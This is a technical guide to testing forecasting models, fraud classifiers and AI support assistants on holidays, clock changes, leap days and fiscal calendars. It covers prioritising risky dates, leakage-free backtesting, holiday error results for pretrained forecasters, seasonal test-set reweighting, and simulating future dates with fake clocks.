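Many retailers use a fiscal year of 52 whole weeks, or 364 days. This is a day or two shorter than the calendar year, so every five or six years they add a week to make up the difference.

The company's rule for ending its financial year determines which years have 53 weeks. If the year ends on the Saturday nearest 31 January, the year starting on 30 January 2028 will have 53 weeks and end on 3 February 2029. If it ends on the last Saturday in January, that year will have only 52 weeks, and the next 53-week year will end in January 2032. Only the finance department can confirm which rule applies.

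The extra week can break a report that has room for only 52. It also shifts every week of the following year, so week 10 no longer covers the same part of the season as week 10 of the year before. A forecasting model that compares weeks by number may then put a holiday in the wrong week, so the calendar should include the last week of the long year and the first quarter of the next.

### Deciding what to test first

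A calendar for several countries can easily run to 100 entries, and few teams can test them all properly. A simple score puts them in order:

score = n × d × c × a

Here n is the number of decisions the system makes in the event window, d is the expected rise in its error rate, and c is the average cost of an error. The last term, a, accounts for the age of the evidence. It is 1 plus the number of full years since the system last passed a test of that date, up to a maximum of 3. It is also 3 for a date the system has never passed and for any date after a major change to the system.

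The best source for d is the company's own record of the same event in earlier years. Governments occasionally publish useful figures too. Cuba's government estimated that keeping summer time would avoid a further evening shortfall of 126 megawatts, 76 through reduced lighting and 50 through solar power, and an electricity forecaster could start from those figures. For faults in date arithmetic, d is the chance that the bug exists multiplied by the share of decisions it would spoil.

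The two systems in this example are invented, as are all the figures below. A card issuer's fraud model makes a million decisions on an ordinary day, and it can err by refusing legitimate purchases or missing fraud. The toy and kitchenware shop's support agent handles 2,000 conversations a day.

| System | Event window | n | Extra errors (n × d) | c | a | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud model | Thanksgiving to Cyber Monday, 25–29 November 2027 | 7,500,000 | 15,000 (0.2%) | $15 | 2 | 450,000 |
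| Fraud model | Leap day, 29 February 2028 | 1,000,000 | 5,000 (0.5%) | $15 | 3 | 225,000 |
| Fraud model | US clock change, 14 March 2027 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 (0.1%) | $15 | 3 | 45,000 |
| Fraud model | Christmas office closure, 24–27 December 2027 | 4,000,000 | 400 (0.01%) | $15 | 2 | 12,000 |
| Support agent | Christmas office closure, 24–27 December 2027 | 16,000 | 1,280 (8%) | $25 | 3 | 96,000 |
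| Support agent | End of gift returns, 29 January–1 February 2028 | 12,000 | 360 (3%) | $30 | 3 | 32,400 |
| Support agent | Thanksgiving to Cyber Monday, 25–29 November 2027 | 20,000 | 400 (2%) | $10 | 2 | 8,000 |
| Support agent | Leap day, 29 February 2028 | 2,000 | 20 (1%) | $10 | 3 | 600 |
| Support agent | US clock change, 14 March 2027 | 2,000 | 10 (0.5%) | $10 | 3 | 300 |

The office closure ranks first for the agent because it depends on colleagues to take its hard cases. It ranks last for the fraud model, which approves or refuses each purchase by itself within a second, so it hardly matters who is at work. Thanksgiving ranks first for the fraud model because people spend large sums at unfamiliar shops, as thieves do with stolen cards. The end of gift returns isn't in the fraud model's calendar.

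These scores are rough. The fraud model's leap-day score assumes a 1% chance of a bug that spoils half the day's decisions. At 2%, the leap day would tie with Thanksgiving. Nobody can tell a 1% chance from a 2% chance for a bug they haven't looked for, so both dates belong at the top. Entries with very different scores, such as the agent's Christmas closure and its clock change, would keep their order under almost any reasonable guess.

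The score also leaves out how much time or money a test takes. If a leap-day test takes the shop an hour, the shop should run it, whatever the ranking. And where an error could injure somebody, a team should test even if the score is low.

How a system uses time can make a date more or less important to test. Cheng and colleagues found that converting everything to a regular local calendar handled clock changes in daily or monthly data, but data recorded hourly or more often still needed special treatment on the days of the change. A fraud model that measures the time between purchases needs that treatment too. On 7 November 2027, a customer in New York could buy petrol at 1.50 a.m. and coffee 20 minutes later, at 1.10 a.m. A program that subtracts one local time from the other gets minus 40 minutes.

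### When dates coincide

Dates that are harmless separately can cause trouble when they overlap, so the owner should sort the finished calendar by date and look for overlaps. European clocks go forward on 28 March 2027, which is Easter Sunday. Many offices will be closed from Good Friday to Easter Monday, and the first quarter ends on the Wednesday. The clocks go back on Sunday 31 October, at the end of the month, and Monday is a public holiday in France, Spain and several other countries. If an overnight job runs twice in the repeated hour and enters October's payments twice, there may be nobody in the office to notice until Tuesday.

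The day of the week matters too. In the mailing-list thread that Inglis (2024) began with *NZ Leap Day Self Pay Petrol Pump Failures*, Tim Parenti wondered why Japan's driving-licence fault had not appeared in 2020. One possible cause of the fault was the numbering of years by imperial reign. Leap years were divisible by four under the previous emperor, but under the present one they leave a remainder of two, as in years 2 and 6. The first leap day of the new reign, in 2020, was a Saturday, when the licence offices may have been closed. Parenti offered this as speculation, but a system that got through a weekend leap day may never have run its weekday jobs on that date, and 29 February 2028 is a Tuesday.

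In most of Kazakhstan, clocks went back an hour at the end of 29 February 2024, so the leap day lasted 25 hours. A contributor to the same thread asked whether anything had broken, and nobody there had an answer.

Tests of age checks need to include 29 February birthdays, even in years that aren't leap years. People born on 29 February 2008 turn 19, the legal drinking age in British Columbia, in 2027. Contributors to the thread disagreed about the day on which such people legally reach a given age, citing English case law for 28 February and an American common-law rule that could make it 27 February. A lawyer in the relevant jurisdiction should confirm the correct date, and the test should run from 27 February to 1 March.

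### Dates for 2027 and 2028

The entries below are a starting point for a company with customers in North America and Europe. The company would add its own dates.

| Date | Event | Why it needs care |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday 14 March 2027 | US clocks go forward | New York and London are four hours apart, instead of five, until 28 March |
| Sunday 28 March 2027 | European clocks go forward | Easter Sunday, three days before the end of the quarter |
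| Sunday 31 October 2027 | European clocks go back | Month-end, with a public holiday in several countries the next day |
| Sunday 7 November 2027 | US clocks go back | Congress may cancel it; Cuba's summer time also ends |
| 25–29 November 2027 | Thanksgiving to Cyber Monday | Month-end follows on the Tuesday |
| 24–28 December 2027 | Christmas and its substitute holidays | Offices close on different days in the US and England |
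| Friday 31 December 2027 | Year-end | US federal holiday, but probably a trading day |
| Tuesday 29 February 2028 | Leap day | A working day and a month-end |
| Sunday 12 March and Sunday 5 November 2028 | US clock changes | Last year's dates are wrong |
| Tuesday 18 April 2028 | US income tax deadline | Three days later than usual |
| Sunday 31 December 2028 | Day 366 | Year-end on a weekend, with few staff at work |

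The American clock changes may not last. Most of the country changes its clocks in March and November, though Hawaii and most of Arizona do not (Lee, *Trump Renews Push to Pass Bill*, 2026). In July 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to make daylight saving time permanent. States could opt out if they acted before it became law (CBS News, *House passes bill to make daylight saving time permanent*, 2026), so neighbouring states might end up an hour apart.

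In late October the Senate seemed unlikely to act before the end of the year (PBS News' *Senate is skeptical about making daylight saving time permanent despite Trump's pressure*, 2026). A month later Senator Rick Scott called for a vote before Christmas (Political Wire's *Renewed Push to Make Daylight Savings Time Permanent*, 2026). The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the owner of these entries should check them that week. Until then each entry needs two correct results, one under current law and one under the bill.

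### Adding a date late

A team can work out the latest day it can start by counting back from the event. Suppose it needs two days to prepare a test, three to run it and study the results, seven to repair a fault and fourteen for the repair to reach most customers' devices. It must then start at least 26 days before the event. Manitoba's 45 days of notice would have left 19 to spare. Cuba's eight days would have covered the test but left only three for the seven-day repair.

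Testers can gain time by starting before a change is official. IANA's July release included the expected rule for the Northwest Territories as inactive lines that anyone could switch on. A team could have tested both outcomes then, more than six weeks before the change took legal effect. Where a government has not yet decided, an engineer can write a similar line and prepare results for both outcomes.

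A test is still worth running with only a week left, mainly to decide what to tell people. *Los teléfonos móviles no seguirán las instrucciones del Gobierno cubano* (2026), from the independent Cuban news site 14ymedio, warned readers two days before the cancelled clock change that they would have to set their smartphones by hand. On 1 November the site reported chaos anyway, and several people complained that the authorities had given too little notice, especially to the elderly. A company with a week left could check its most important appointments, send customers the correct times and put extra staff on the phones.

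Some governments change the clocks without notice. A contributor to the tz mailing list (2026) recalls sudden changes in Turkey and Egypt, after which airlines and government offices kept different hours from companies and tourists. A team can't test such a date beforehand, but it can build a switch that lets staff correct the offset for one place by hand, and test it in a quiet week with a simulated change.

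## Testing on past holidays and seasons

Most dates on a test calendar have happened before, so a team can often prepare for next Christmas by backtesting the system on data from the last few Christmases. Forecasters have done this for decades with data such as sales figures. The method also suits classifiers and support assistants, which can be tested on stored messages.

### Moving the start forward

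In *Holiday Demand Forecasting in the Electric Utility Industry*, Xie and Chien (2016), who work for the statistical software company SAS, tested their models on past holidays using ten years of hourly electricity demand from New England. They fitted the models to data from 2004 to 2008 and forecast ten public holidays in 2009. They then moved both periods forward one year at a time until they had forecast the holidays of 2013, which gave each holiday five tests.

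For most systems the steps are much the same:

1. Write down the event windows, the control dates and the measure of error before running anything. Otherwise it is tempting to pick the window that makes the system look good.
2. Choose the forecast origin, the moment at which the system has to produce its output, to match a real decision. If a shop orders its Christmas stock on 1 November, a forecast made on 23 December is no use to it.
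3. Remove everything that arrived after the origin.
4. Add the calendar facts that people had at the origin, such as the holidays in the coming weeks.
5. Run the system and save the output.
6. Move the origin forward by a day, a week or a year, and repeat.
7. Average the errors separately for each event window, for the control dates and for the other ordinary days.

The choice of which days count as a holiday affects the results for both the holiday and the ordinary days it is compared with. *Rule-based Autoregressive Moving Average Models for Forecasting Load on Special Days* (2018) examines nine years of French electricity demand, which was noticeably below normal on days next to a holiday but well above its level on the holiday itself. *Spatial Weather, Socio-Economic and Political Risks in Probabilistic Load Forecasting* (2024) treats the 20 days from 18 December to 6 January as a single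 winter holiday period, because demand stays low throughout. A tester who counts only 25 and 26 December as the holiday puts the other 18 days among the ordinary ones, which makes ordinary days look harder to forecast and Christmas look less unusual.

### Keeping later information out

Xie and Chien gave their models the measured temperature for each hour of the holiday. A utility would have had only forecast temperatures, so its errors would probably have been larger. The comparison between methods is still fair because they all had the same advantage.

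Leaks through data cleaning are easier to overlook. In *Predictive Modelling of Solid Waste Generation through Time Series Analysis*, Dey, Chatterjee and Chakrabarti (2026) prepared seven years of daily waste figures from a town in Sri Lanka. They filled a gap on 5 November 2015 with 44,075 kg, halfway between the figures for the 4th and the 6th. The filled value did no harm because they tested their models on data from 2018. But in a backtest that forecast 6 November from the evening before, half of that value would come from the figure being forecast.

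Data cleaning can also remove the event being tested. The records for 13 August 2015 show 159,020 kg, several times the usual amount, and the cleaning procedure replaced that figure with the one from a week earlier. The entry was probably a mistake, but the same procedure could remove a real festival peak. Cheng and colleagues avoid this in Google's tool by estimating holiday effects before they remove outliers.

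A backtest should use the holiday list as it stood at the forecast origin. In a backtest of British sales in September 2022, forecasts made before the bank holiday for the Queen's funeral was announced should not include it. A backtest of Eid may need both possible dates.

A pretrained model's training data may include the test period, and no cut-off in the tester's own data can prevent that leak. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) calls for test periods that begin after all the pretraining data ends. It also says that researchers have shown a significant effect from such contamination only in isolated cases, and that the size of subtler leaks, through related series from the same period, is largely unknown. Language models have the same problem. If a model finished training in the spring of 2026, its training data may include reports of the delivery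 delays of Christmas 2025, and a replay of that Christmas could make the model look better than it is.

To check for the other leaks, the tester replaces everything dated after the origin, except the calendar facts from step 4, with nonsense and reruns the system with the same random settings. If the output changes, the system is using later information.

A system can also have the right calendar and use it poorly. Dey and colleagues gave holiday information to four models that predicted a town's waste: Prophet, a statistical model called SARIMAX, and two neural networks, LSTM and GRU. Waste fell by 5.56% on holidays in 2018. SARIMAX and GRU predicted slight rises, Prophet a fall of 0.26% and LSTM a fall of 15.29%. One year of holidays is weak evidence, since collections in the same town went from 17 to 46 tonnes within four days in August 2015, so a holiday drop of 1.2 tonnes could be partly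 chance. Still, comparing the predicted change with the real one takes a few minutes and can show that a model barely responds to its holiday input.

### Scaled errors and last week's figure

To compare how several systems perform on holidays, a tester needs a measure that works for both bus passengers and megawatts. Many forecasters use the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE. It starts from the seasonal-naive forecast, which copies the value from one season earlier. For hourly data with a weekly pattern, that is the value from the same hour a week earlier.

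MASE = average error of the forecast ÷ average error of the seasonal-naive forecast over the history

Both averages ignore whether a forecast was too high or too low. Suppose copying last week's sales would have missed a bakery's actual sales by an average of 20 loaves a day over the past year. A forecast that misses by 10 loaves scores 0.5, and one that misses by 60 scores 3.

A score of 2 on a holiday means that the error was twice as large as a typical error from copying last week. The history in the second half of the formula consists mostly of ordinary days, so copying last week would not necessarily have done better on that holiday. In the study by Kreusel and colleagues, the seasonal-naive forecast itself scored 2.94 on holidays and 0.97 on other days.

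Copying last week also lets one holiday spoil two forecasts, its own and the one for a week later. The forecast for Christmas Day copies a working day in December, and the forecast for New Year's Day copies Christmas. If the day a week after a holiday is an ordinary one, its error counts toward the ordinary-day average.

### Four pretrained models and seven ways to write a date

Kreusel and colleagues tested Chronos-2, TabPFN-TS-3, TiRex-2 and TimesFM-3, all of which can forecast a new series without further training. The nine datasets covered road traffic in Madrid, subway and bus journeys in New York, bicycle hire in Washington, water use in Alicante, and four electricity series from south-western Germany. Each dataset included a year of hourly test data. The models forecast 24 hours at a time, starting at midnight.

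The researchers wanted to know how much it matters how a calendar is written down. They gave every model the hour, the weekday and whether the day was a public holiday, in seven different codings. Three codings described only the date. The other four used past averages, so instead of "Tuesday, 8 a.m." the model received the average value for Tuesdays at 8 a.m. in its history. Here are the results for TimesFM-3, averaged over the nine datasets:

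| Calendar information | All days | Holidays | Other days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6542 | 2.1180 | 0.6021 |
| Hour and weekday as numbers, plus a holiday flag | 0.6306 | 1.3840 | 0.6032 |
| A yes/no column for every hour and weekday, plus a holiday flag | 0.6370 | 1.5529 | 0.6036 |
| Hour and weekday as points on a circle, plus a holiday flag | 0.6263 | 1.3128 | 0.6014 |
| Past averages, with holidays counted as Sundays | 0.6275 | 0.9969 | 0.6134 |
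| Past averages, with holidays as an eighth day of the week | 0.6302 | 1.0566 | 0.6139 |
| Past averages, with holidays on each weekday kept apart | 0.6397 | 1.2499 | 0.6165 |
| Two past averages, one by weekday and one by holiday | 0.6472 | 1.0305 | 0.6328 |

Every coding reduced the error on holidays, and the best one more than halved it.

A team that looked only at the average error in the first column would choose the circle coding, which has the lowest at 0.6263. The Sunday coding is second at 0.6275, about 0.2% higher. On holidays, however, the circle coding's error is 1.313, which is 32% larger than the Sunday coding's 0.997.

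The averages are so close because holidays are rare. If s is the share of holidays, the circle coding's scores give:

0.6263 = s × 1.3128 + (1 − s) × 0.6014

s = 0.0249 ÷ 0.7114 = 0.035

Holidays make up about 3.5% of the test, or 13 days a year. The share differs slightly in other rows because the number of holidays varies between datasets. At 3.5%, the Sunday coding's advantage of 0.316 per holiday becomes 0.011 when averaged over all days, and a disadvantage of 0.012 on each of the other days is enough to cancel it.

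The better choice depends on what the errors cost. If a unit of error costs about 10% more on a holiday than on another day, the Sunday coding is better. For an electricity company or a bus operator, the difference could easily be larger.

The team knows in advance which days are holidays, so it can use the Sunday coding on those days and the circle coding on the rest. This would bring the average down to about 0.615, lower than any row in the table. That figure is a little optimistic, because it comes from choosing and scoring the codings on the same year. The team should choose the codings on one year and check them on the next.

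The coding that works best for one model may barely help another. Chronos-2 had its lowest holiday error, 1.229, with two separate averages. With the same coding, TiRex-2 scored 2.100, only slightly better than its 2.156 without a calendar. Of the 28 combinations of model and coding, 26 had a lower holiday error than the same model without a calendar, and both exceptions used TiRex-2. A team that changes its forecasting model therefore has to repeat the holiday test, even if the calendar data stay the same.

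Kreusel and colleagues also included a much simpler baseline, which is worth copying. They used the table of past averages alone as a forecast, counting holidays as Sundays. It scored 1.537 on holidays, better than any of the four pretrained models without a calendar, which ranged from 2.118 to 2.820. On other days it was far worse than all of them. A test report should state plainly when a system can't beat this kind of baseline on public holidays.

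These results are limited because each dataset had a single test year, so the models were tested on each holiday only once in each place. The nine datasets come from only five places. The split also counts the days next to a holiday as ordinary, although the French figures suggest that many are not. The researchers say that using a history longer than a year still needs to be tested.

Training-data leaks are an unlikely explanation for the holiday errors. To the researchers' knowledge, none of the datasets was in the models' training data, although related series may have been, since some test years are old, such as 2012 for the Washington bicycles. Any such overlap should have improved the forecasts. TabPFN-TS-3, which was trained only on synthetic data, had the largest holiday error of the four models without a calendar.

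Ziel (2018), in *Modeling public holidays in load forecasting*, compared 31 ways of coding holidays for German electricity demand. According to Kreusel and colleagues' summary, modelling holidays cut forecast errors by more than 80% on holidays and by about 10% on ordinary days, but dividing holidays into finer groups did not consistently help. Forecasts for ordinary days probably improved because a model without a holiday calendar treats low demand on a Thursday holiday as normal, and then forecasts too little demand for the next Thursday.

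Calendar information helped the modern models less. TimesFM-3's holiday error fell by 53% at best, and its error on ordinary days didn't fall much with any coding of the calendar. The two studies used different data and different starting points, so the smaller improvement doesn't show that the older methods were better, but a team can't take Ziel's 80% as an estimate for its own system.

Local calendars can also improve forecasts. Dahl, Brun and colleagues (2018) added school holidays and other local data to forecasts of district heating demand. Accuracy improved slightly on average and more on holidays, so here too the average understated the benefit on holidays.

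### Spring Festival on one air route

In *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the travel company Trip.com tested forecasts of daily ticket sales on a domestic air route in China. The forecasts covered 1 to 23 February 2026, and the last nine days were the official Spring Festival holiday.

They compared TimesFM using past sales alone, Prophet with holiday information, and an agent built on a language model. The agent looked up the holiday, found the matching days in the previous year's sales and edited TimesFM's forecast. During the festival, the average percentage errors were 263% for TimesFM, 156% for Prophet and 33% for the agent.

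Sales on this route fall sharply during the festival, but TimesFM's forecast stayed roughly at the pre-holiday level. Percentage errors make forecasts that are too high look especially bad. If an airline sells 400 tickets, a forecast of 1,200 is 200% wrong, but a forecast of zero is only 100% wrong. The errors in tickets, which the researchers rescaled to hide the real volumes, were 857, 507 and 102. They fall in the same order as the percentage errors, so the ranking doesn't depend on using percentages.

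Much of the agent's lead over TimesFM probably came from using calendar information. TimesFM had no holiday information, and for the festival the agent replaced its figures with day-by-day values from 2025. A short program could do that too. Liao and colleagues didn't include such a program in the comparison, so their results show the value of looking up the previous year's festival figures but not of having a language model do it.

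They also ran a longer forecast, from 31 December to 5 May, which is more useful to a tester. Over the 126 days, the agent's average error was 186 and Prophet's was 183. During Spring Festival, the agent's error was 89, compared with Prophet's 509. But on the 106 days outside the four holiday windows, the agent's average error works out at 205 and Prophet's at 153.

The agent's error was about a third higher than Prophet's on ordinary days and far lower on holidays, so their overall averages were almost equal. TimesFM's error on the same 106 ordinary days works out at 204, close to the agent's, as expected, since the agent left most of TimesFM's forecasts for those days unchanged. Adding the agent's holiday corrections to Prophet's forecasts might have given a lower error than any of the three methods.

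The evidence is limited. It comes from one air route, the main comparison covers one festival, and the researchers were testing their own system. The nine holiday days in that festival are not independent cases, because anything unusual that affected travel that February could have affected all nine.

### What three years can show

Suppose a forecast was too high by 8%, 12% and 19% at three successive Christmases. The average error is 13%, but the usual 95% confidence interval for the long-run average runs from about −1% to 27%. Three Christmases without a failure are also weak evidence that a system is reliable, because a system with a 60% chance of failing each Christmas would still get through three in a row about one time in 16.

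Comparing those three Christmases with ordinary days can provide some of the missing evidence. Suppose the error at each Christmas was larger than the errors on 95% of ordinary days in the same year. If Christmas were like any other day, the chance of this would be 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. Three years of data can therefore show clearly that a holiday is a problem, but they give only a rough idea of how large next year's error will be.

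Short histories also make it harder to repair a model. Xie and Chien repeated their backtest with less data. Averaging their results over the ten holidays gives these percentage errors:

| Years of history | Holidays ignored | A separate hourly pattern for each holiday |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| Three | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| One | 8.4% | 9.6% |

Three years of data worked almost as well as five. With one year, adding separate holiday patterns made the forecasts worse on nine of the ten holidays, all but Thanksgiving. The model didn't shrink its holiday estimates toward zero, as Prophet does, so anything unusual about last year's holiday went straight into the forecast. A single year also left less data for fitting the rest of the model, including its many temperature terms, but that can't explain why adding the holiday patterns made the forecasts worse.

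A support team can get thousands of messages in a single Christmas, enough to measure precisely how the assistant did that year but not how much its results vary from one Christmas to another. If the assistant had the wrong returns policy that year, most of its errors had the same cause. Each year's results belong in a separate row of the test report, next to the average.

### Pooling holidays and places

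When one holiday has too few examples, a team can pool it with similar holidays. The results for the codings suggest that this often helps. One coding gave holidays a separate average for each weekday, so the average for a Monday holiday was based only on earlier Monday holidays. A history of 49 weeks might contain one or two of those, and sometimes none. All four models did worse on holidays with this coding than with the one that grouped all holidays together.

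Pooling holidays fails when their demand patterns differ. Xie and Chien tried treating every holiday as a weekend day. This cut the forecast error for Thanksgiving from 14.1% to 6.1%, but raised it from 2.7% to 8.1% for Veterans Day, when many Americans go to work as usual. Giving Thanksgiving its own hourly pattern reduced its error further, to 3.1%, because people start cooking early that day and demand peaks in the morning. In France, demand was considerably higher on Christmas Day and other winter holidays than on holidays at warmer times of year, so pooling the raw figures would confuse the effect of the holiday with the effect of heating.

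Pooling a holiday's effect is usually safer than pooling the raw values. Cheng and colleagues use the days around a holiday to estimate what each day of it would have looked like otherwise, then subtract that estimate from the actual value. They do this separately for each day of a long holiday, because the first day of the Thanksgiving window may be nothing like the fifth, and then smooth each day's effect across the years. A tester could average such effects over several similar holidays.

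Some combinations have no past example. If two holidays fall on the same day, Google's tool uses the larger of their two increases instead of adding them, on the principle that people can only take the day off once. If one holiday usually adds 300 sales and the other 200, the tool predicts 300 more. That assumption is sensible for a family shopping trip, but a tester should check it against any past overlap in the company's own data.

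Pooling places is attractive because a chain with ten shops has ten versions of every Christmas. These versions are not independent, since all the shops share the same economy, the same advertising and often the same snow. A standard formula gives a rough idea of what they are worth:

effective cases = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of shops and r is the correlation between their errors. With ten shops and a correlation of 0.5, one Christmas is equivalent to 1.8 independent cases. Three years of records contain 30 cases but are equivalent to only five or six independent ones. Errors from shops in different countries would probably be less correlated, so those shops would add more.

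Comparing places that don't share a holiday helps show whether the holiday caused an error. On 6 January, shops in Bavaria close for Epiphany while shops in Berlin stay open. If a forecast goes wrong only in Bavaria, the team has good reason to suspect the holiday, because Berlin had the same date and day of the week. An error in both places probably has another cause.

### Changing the mix of a test set

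Often the seasonal change is simpler, and people send classifiers and assistants the same types of requests in different proportions. A team can estimate the effect without collecting new data by calculating accuracy for each type of request, then averaging the results weighted by each type's expected share that season.

Suppose a shop's assistant gets 95% of ordinary requests right and 70% of returns requests. In September, returns are 5% of the traffic:

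0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 70% = 93.75%

In early January, they rise to 30%:

0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 70% = 87.5%

The share of wrong answers doubles, from 6.25% to 12.5%, even though the assistant handles each type of request as well as before. The share of returns can be estimated from last January's records, but because this is only an estimate, it is worth trying a range. Each extra ten percentage points of returns lowers overall accuracy by 2.5 points, so accuracy would be 90% with returns at 20% of traffic and 85% with returns at 40%.

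Reweighting makes a small sample matter more. If the September test set has 1,000 requests, only 50 are returns, and each now counts six times as much as it did. The 70% accuracy on returns is uncertain by about 13 points in either direction. With September's weights, this hardly affects overall accuracy, which is uncertain by about 1.5 points. With January's weights, the uncertainty in overall accuracy grows to about four points, so the true figure could easily be 84% or 91%. Labelling another 150 returns requests would roughly halve that uncertainty.

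### When the requests themselves change

The calculation assumes that January's returns are like September's, only more numerous. At the toy and kitchenware shop, many January returns differ because they are gifts. A person returning a gift may have no order number, may want a voucher instead of a refund and has until the end of January to ask. If half of January's returns are gifts and the assistant gets only 50% of those right, its accuracy on returns falls to 60% and its overall accuracy to 84.5%. Reweighting the September requests could not have predicted this, because none of them was about a gift.

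tianpan.co's *Eval Sets Have Seasons*, a practitioner's blog post, describes a more extreme case. A financial assistant had a test set of 800 questions from the summer. On the first Monday after the American tax filing season opened, half of the questions were suddenly about tax, and many customers wanted to know how to report a form called the 1099-K. The test set contained no such question. The post gives no company or data, so it illustrates the problem without showing how common it is.

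The post suggests comparing each topic's share of live traffic with its share of the test set. This would show that returns are under-represented, but it might miss gift returns if the shop files every return under one heading. Somebody should also read a few dozen messages from last season. If they include a type of request that the test set lacks, the team needs new examples of it, because giving existing examples more weight won't cover it.

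Last season's messages are the best source of those examples, but the answers given then may now be wrong. If the shop accepted returns until the middle of January last year and accepts them until the end of January this year, a return request dated 20 January should have been refused last year but should be accepted now. An employee who has read the current policy should relabel the old messages. The archive also leaves out customers who gave up before writing anything, and there may have been quite a few if the assistant handled gift returns badly last year.

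## Running a system under a shifted clock

To test a shop's assistant on a date like 29 February 2028, the tester has to run the current system with its clocks set to that date. A backtest is of little use because there are no customer messages from that day yet. The shop may have some from 29 February 2024, but the assistant, the products and the returns policy have probably all changed since then.

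### Three ways to change the date

Programs normally get the time from the operating system, often in dozens of places. Developers can instead make the time an input, like a price or a name. Microsoft advises putting a small component called IClock between the program and the system clock. In normal use it returns the real time, and in a test a substitute called FakeClock returns whatever time the tester chose. A developer can then run the same calculation for 28 February, 29 February and 31 December in less than a second, after every change to the code. But FakeClock returns a fixed time, so testing what a scheduler does while waiting for half past two requires a substitute clock that moves.

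Interception suits programs that nobody can rewrite. A small library loads with the program and answers its requests for the time. On Linux, the free library libfaketime does this for individual applications. CFO's *Testing the Code* describes an earlier tool, from the year-2000 repairs, that cost $10,000 to $30,000 and made old software accept any date as the current one. Interception misses programs that bypass the shared system library, as programs written in Go usually do. The tester should therefore have each program print the date before the test starts.

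The most expensive way to run a system under a shifted clock is to build a separate environment, with the servers, database and apps copied onto their own machines and every clock changed. It may be the only option for a phone or a payment terminal. Someone has to switch off automatic time synchronisation, or the machines will soon return to the real date. The computer maker Digital warned its customers not to vary the clock widely on a machine in live use. It also told them to make a complete backup before the test and to check that no licence key would expire during it.

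Combining two of these methods can expose code that reads the time from the wrong source. The tester sets FakeClock to 29 February 2028 and uses libfaketime to change the system time the program sees to a date in 2040. If 2040 appears in the output, part of the program isn't using FakeClock.

### What the year-2000 testers did

The best-known date test took place in the late 1990s, when many programs stored years as two digits and could not distinguish 2000 from 1900. In its guide *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997), GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, told federal agencies that they might need a separate test facility to keep tests from contaminating or disrupting live systems. It also asked them to plan for outside organisations sending no data or bad data.

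A second guide, GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1998), dealt with testing alone. GAO had been circulating a draft since June of that year, as Nextgov's *GAO circulates draft Y2K testing guide* (1998) reported. According to The IT Law Wiki, agencies were to set up the organisation and equipment for testing, then work through four levels, each covering more of the system. The same levels would suit a leap-day test at the invented toy and kitchenware shop:

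| Level | What the shop runs with the clocks at 29 February 2028 |
|---|---|
| Software unit | The function that works out when a one-year guarantee ends |
| Integration | That function together with the order database and the deadline lookup |
| System acceptance | The whole assistant, on a set of customer messages, with the support manager judging the answers |
| End to end | A purchase, a delivery date from the parcel carrier, a return, and a refund through the payment company |

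Testing individual functions first makes faults easier to find, because an end-to-end run can fail in many places. Larger tests are still necessary, since two functions can each pass their own tests but disagree about the day a guarantee ends. The shop can't shift the parcel carrier's clock, so the end-to-end test needs the carrier's test service, if it has one, or recorded carrier replies with the dates changed.

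ESJ's *The Need for Year 2000 Testing* (1999) told testers to ask whether anyone entered dates with a special meaning, such as 9/9/99. A modern equivalent might be an open-ended offer that somebody gave an end date of 31 December 2027 because it seemed far away. A test will find this problem only if it uses that offer, which is one reason HP's *Testing Your Code for Year 2000 Readiness* warns that testing is no substitute for investigating the code.

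### When the clocks disagree

*Microsoft Y2K*, a checklist for year-2000 testers, includes the question of what happens if a program shares a network with a machine set to the wrong year. A shifted-clock test normally creates this mismatch, because systems outside the test keep the real date.

Secure connections usually fail first. Servers prove their identity with certificates that have an end date, and public certificates issued since March 2026 last at most 200 days. A computer set to February 2028 will treat all of today's public certificates as expired. Many offices also use a login system called Kerberos, which by default allows clocks to differ by only five minutes, according to Microsoft. For reasons like these, Microsoft generally advises against moving the system clock. A team that moves it anyway needs its own test certificates, valid until about 2030.

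These failures are easy to miss in an AI system. An assistant that can't reach the order database may apologise and transfer the customer to a colleague, and a tester who reads only the reply could mark it correct.

A control date helps separate faults in the set-up from faults in the system. For Tuesday 29 February 2028, a suitable control is Tuesday 8 February, with the clocks shifted in the same way. If the connection fails on both dates, the fault is in the set-up. Comparing the shifted leap day with an ordinary run in December 2026, when the clocks are not shifted, would not separate the two kinds of fault.

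Live web pages cause a different problem. An agent that searches the web on its simulated leap day will find pages from December 2026. It may ignore the shop's delivery notice as more than a year old, or see the real date on a news page and use that instead, so the test runs on the wrong day without anyone realising. Testers can avoid both problems by using saved copies of the pages, with the dates changed to match the simulated clock.

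Files have dates too. If the tester copies the returns policies into the test environment today, they will all have the same date and look almost 15 months old on the simulated leap day. An agent that picks the policy with the latest file date can then pick the wrong one. The tester should give each file a suitable date before the run.

A program that uses its own clock to put the date in the prompt will normally write the simulated date. Shifting the clock on the shop's machine doesn't change a date that the model's provider adds on its own servers, so the model may receive two different dates. Since the date in the prompt can affect even answers that have nothing to do with dates, the tester should record the complete prompt where the provider allows it.

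### One simulated time for an agent and its tools

Agents work for hours, start other programs and wait for replies, so testing them means keeping more clocks in sync. *SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test system from Apple that gives an agent and the programs around it the same simulated time. The system runs existing agents such as Claude Code and Codex without changes to their source code.

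SCLATE keeps a list of coming events, including new tasks, notifications, the start and end of work sessions, and overnight jobs. While the agent or one of its tools is busy, the simulated clock runs at normal speed, because jumping ahead mid-task would disrupt timers and running programs. When the agent and its tools are idle, the clock jumps to the next event. libfaketime supplies the simulated time to the agent's programs and its memory system, so the prompt, the shell, new files, stored memories and scheduled jobs all use the same time.

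Jung and colleagues adapted MetaClaw, a benchmark with 346 rounds of work over 30 simulated working days. MetaClaw originally gave the date only in the prompt, so an agent that checked the computer's clock would have seen a different date. In SCLATE, the 30 working days span 40 calendar days and take a median of 5.9 real hours to run. In one run, 70 clock jumps skipped 39.5 days of nights, weekends and other gaps in 22 seconds.

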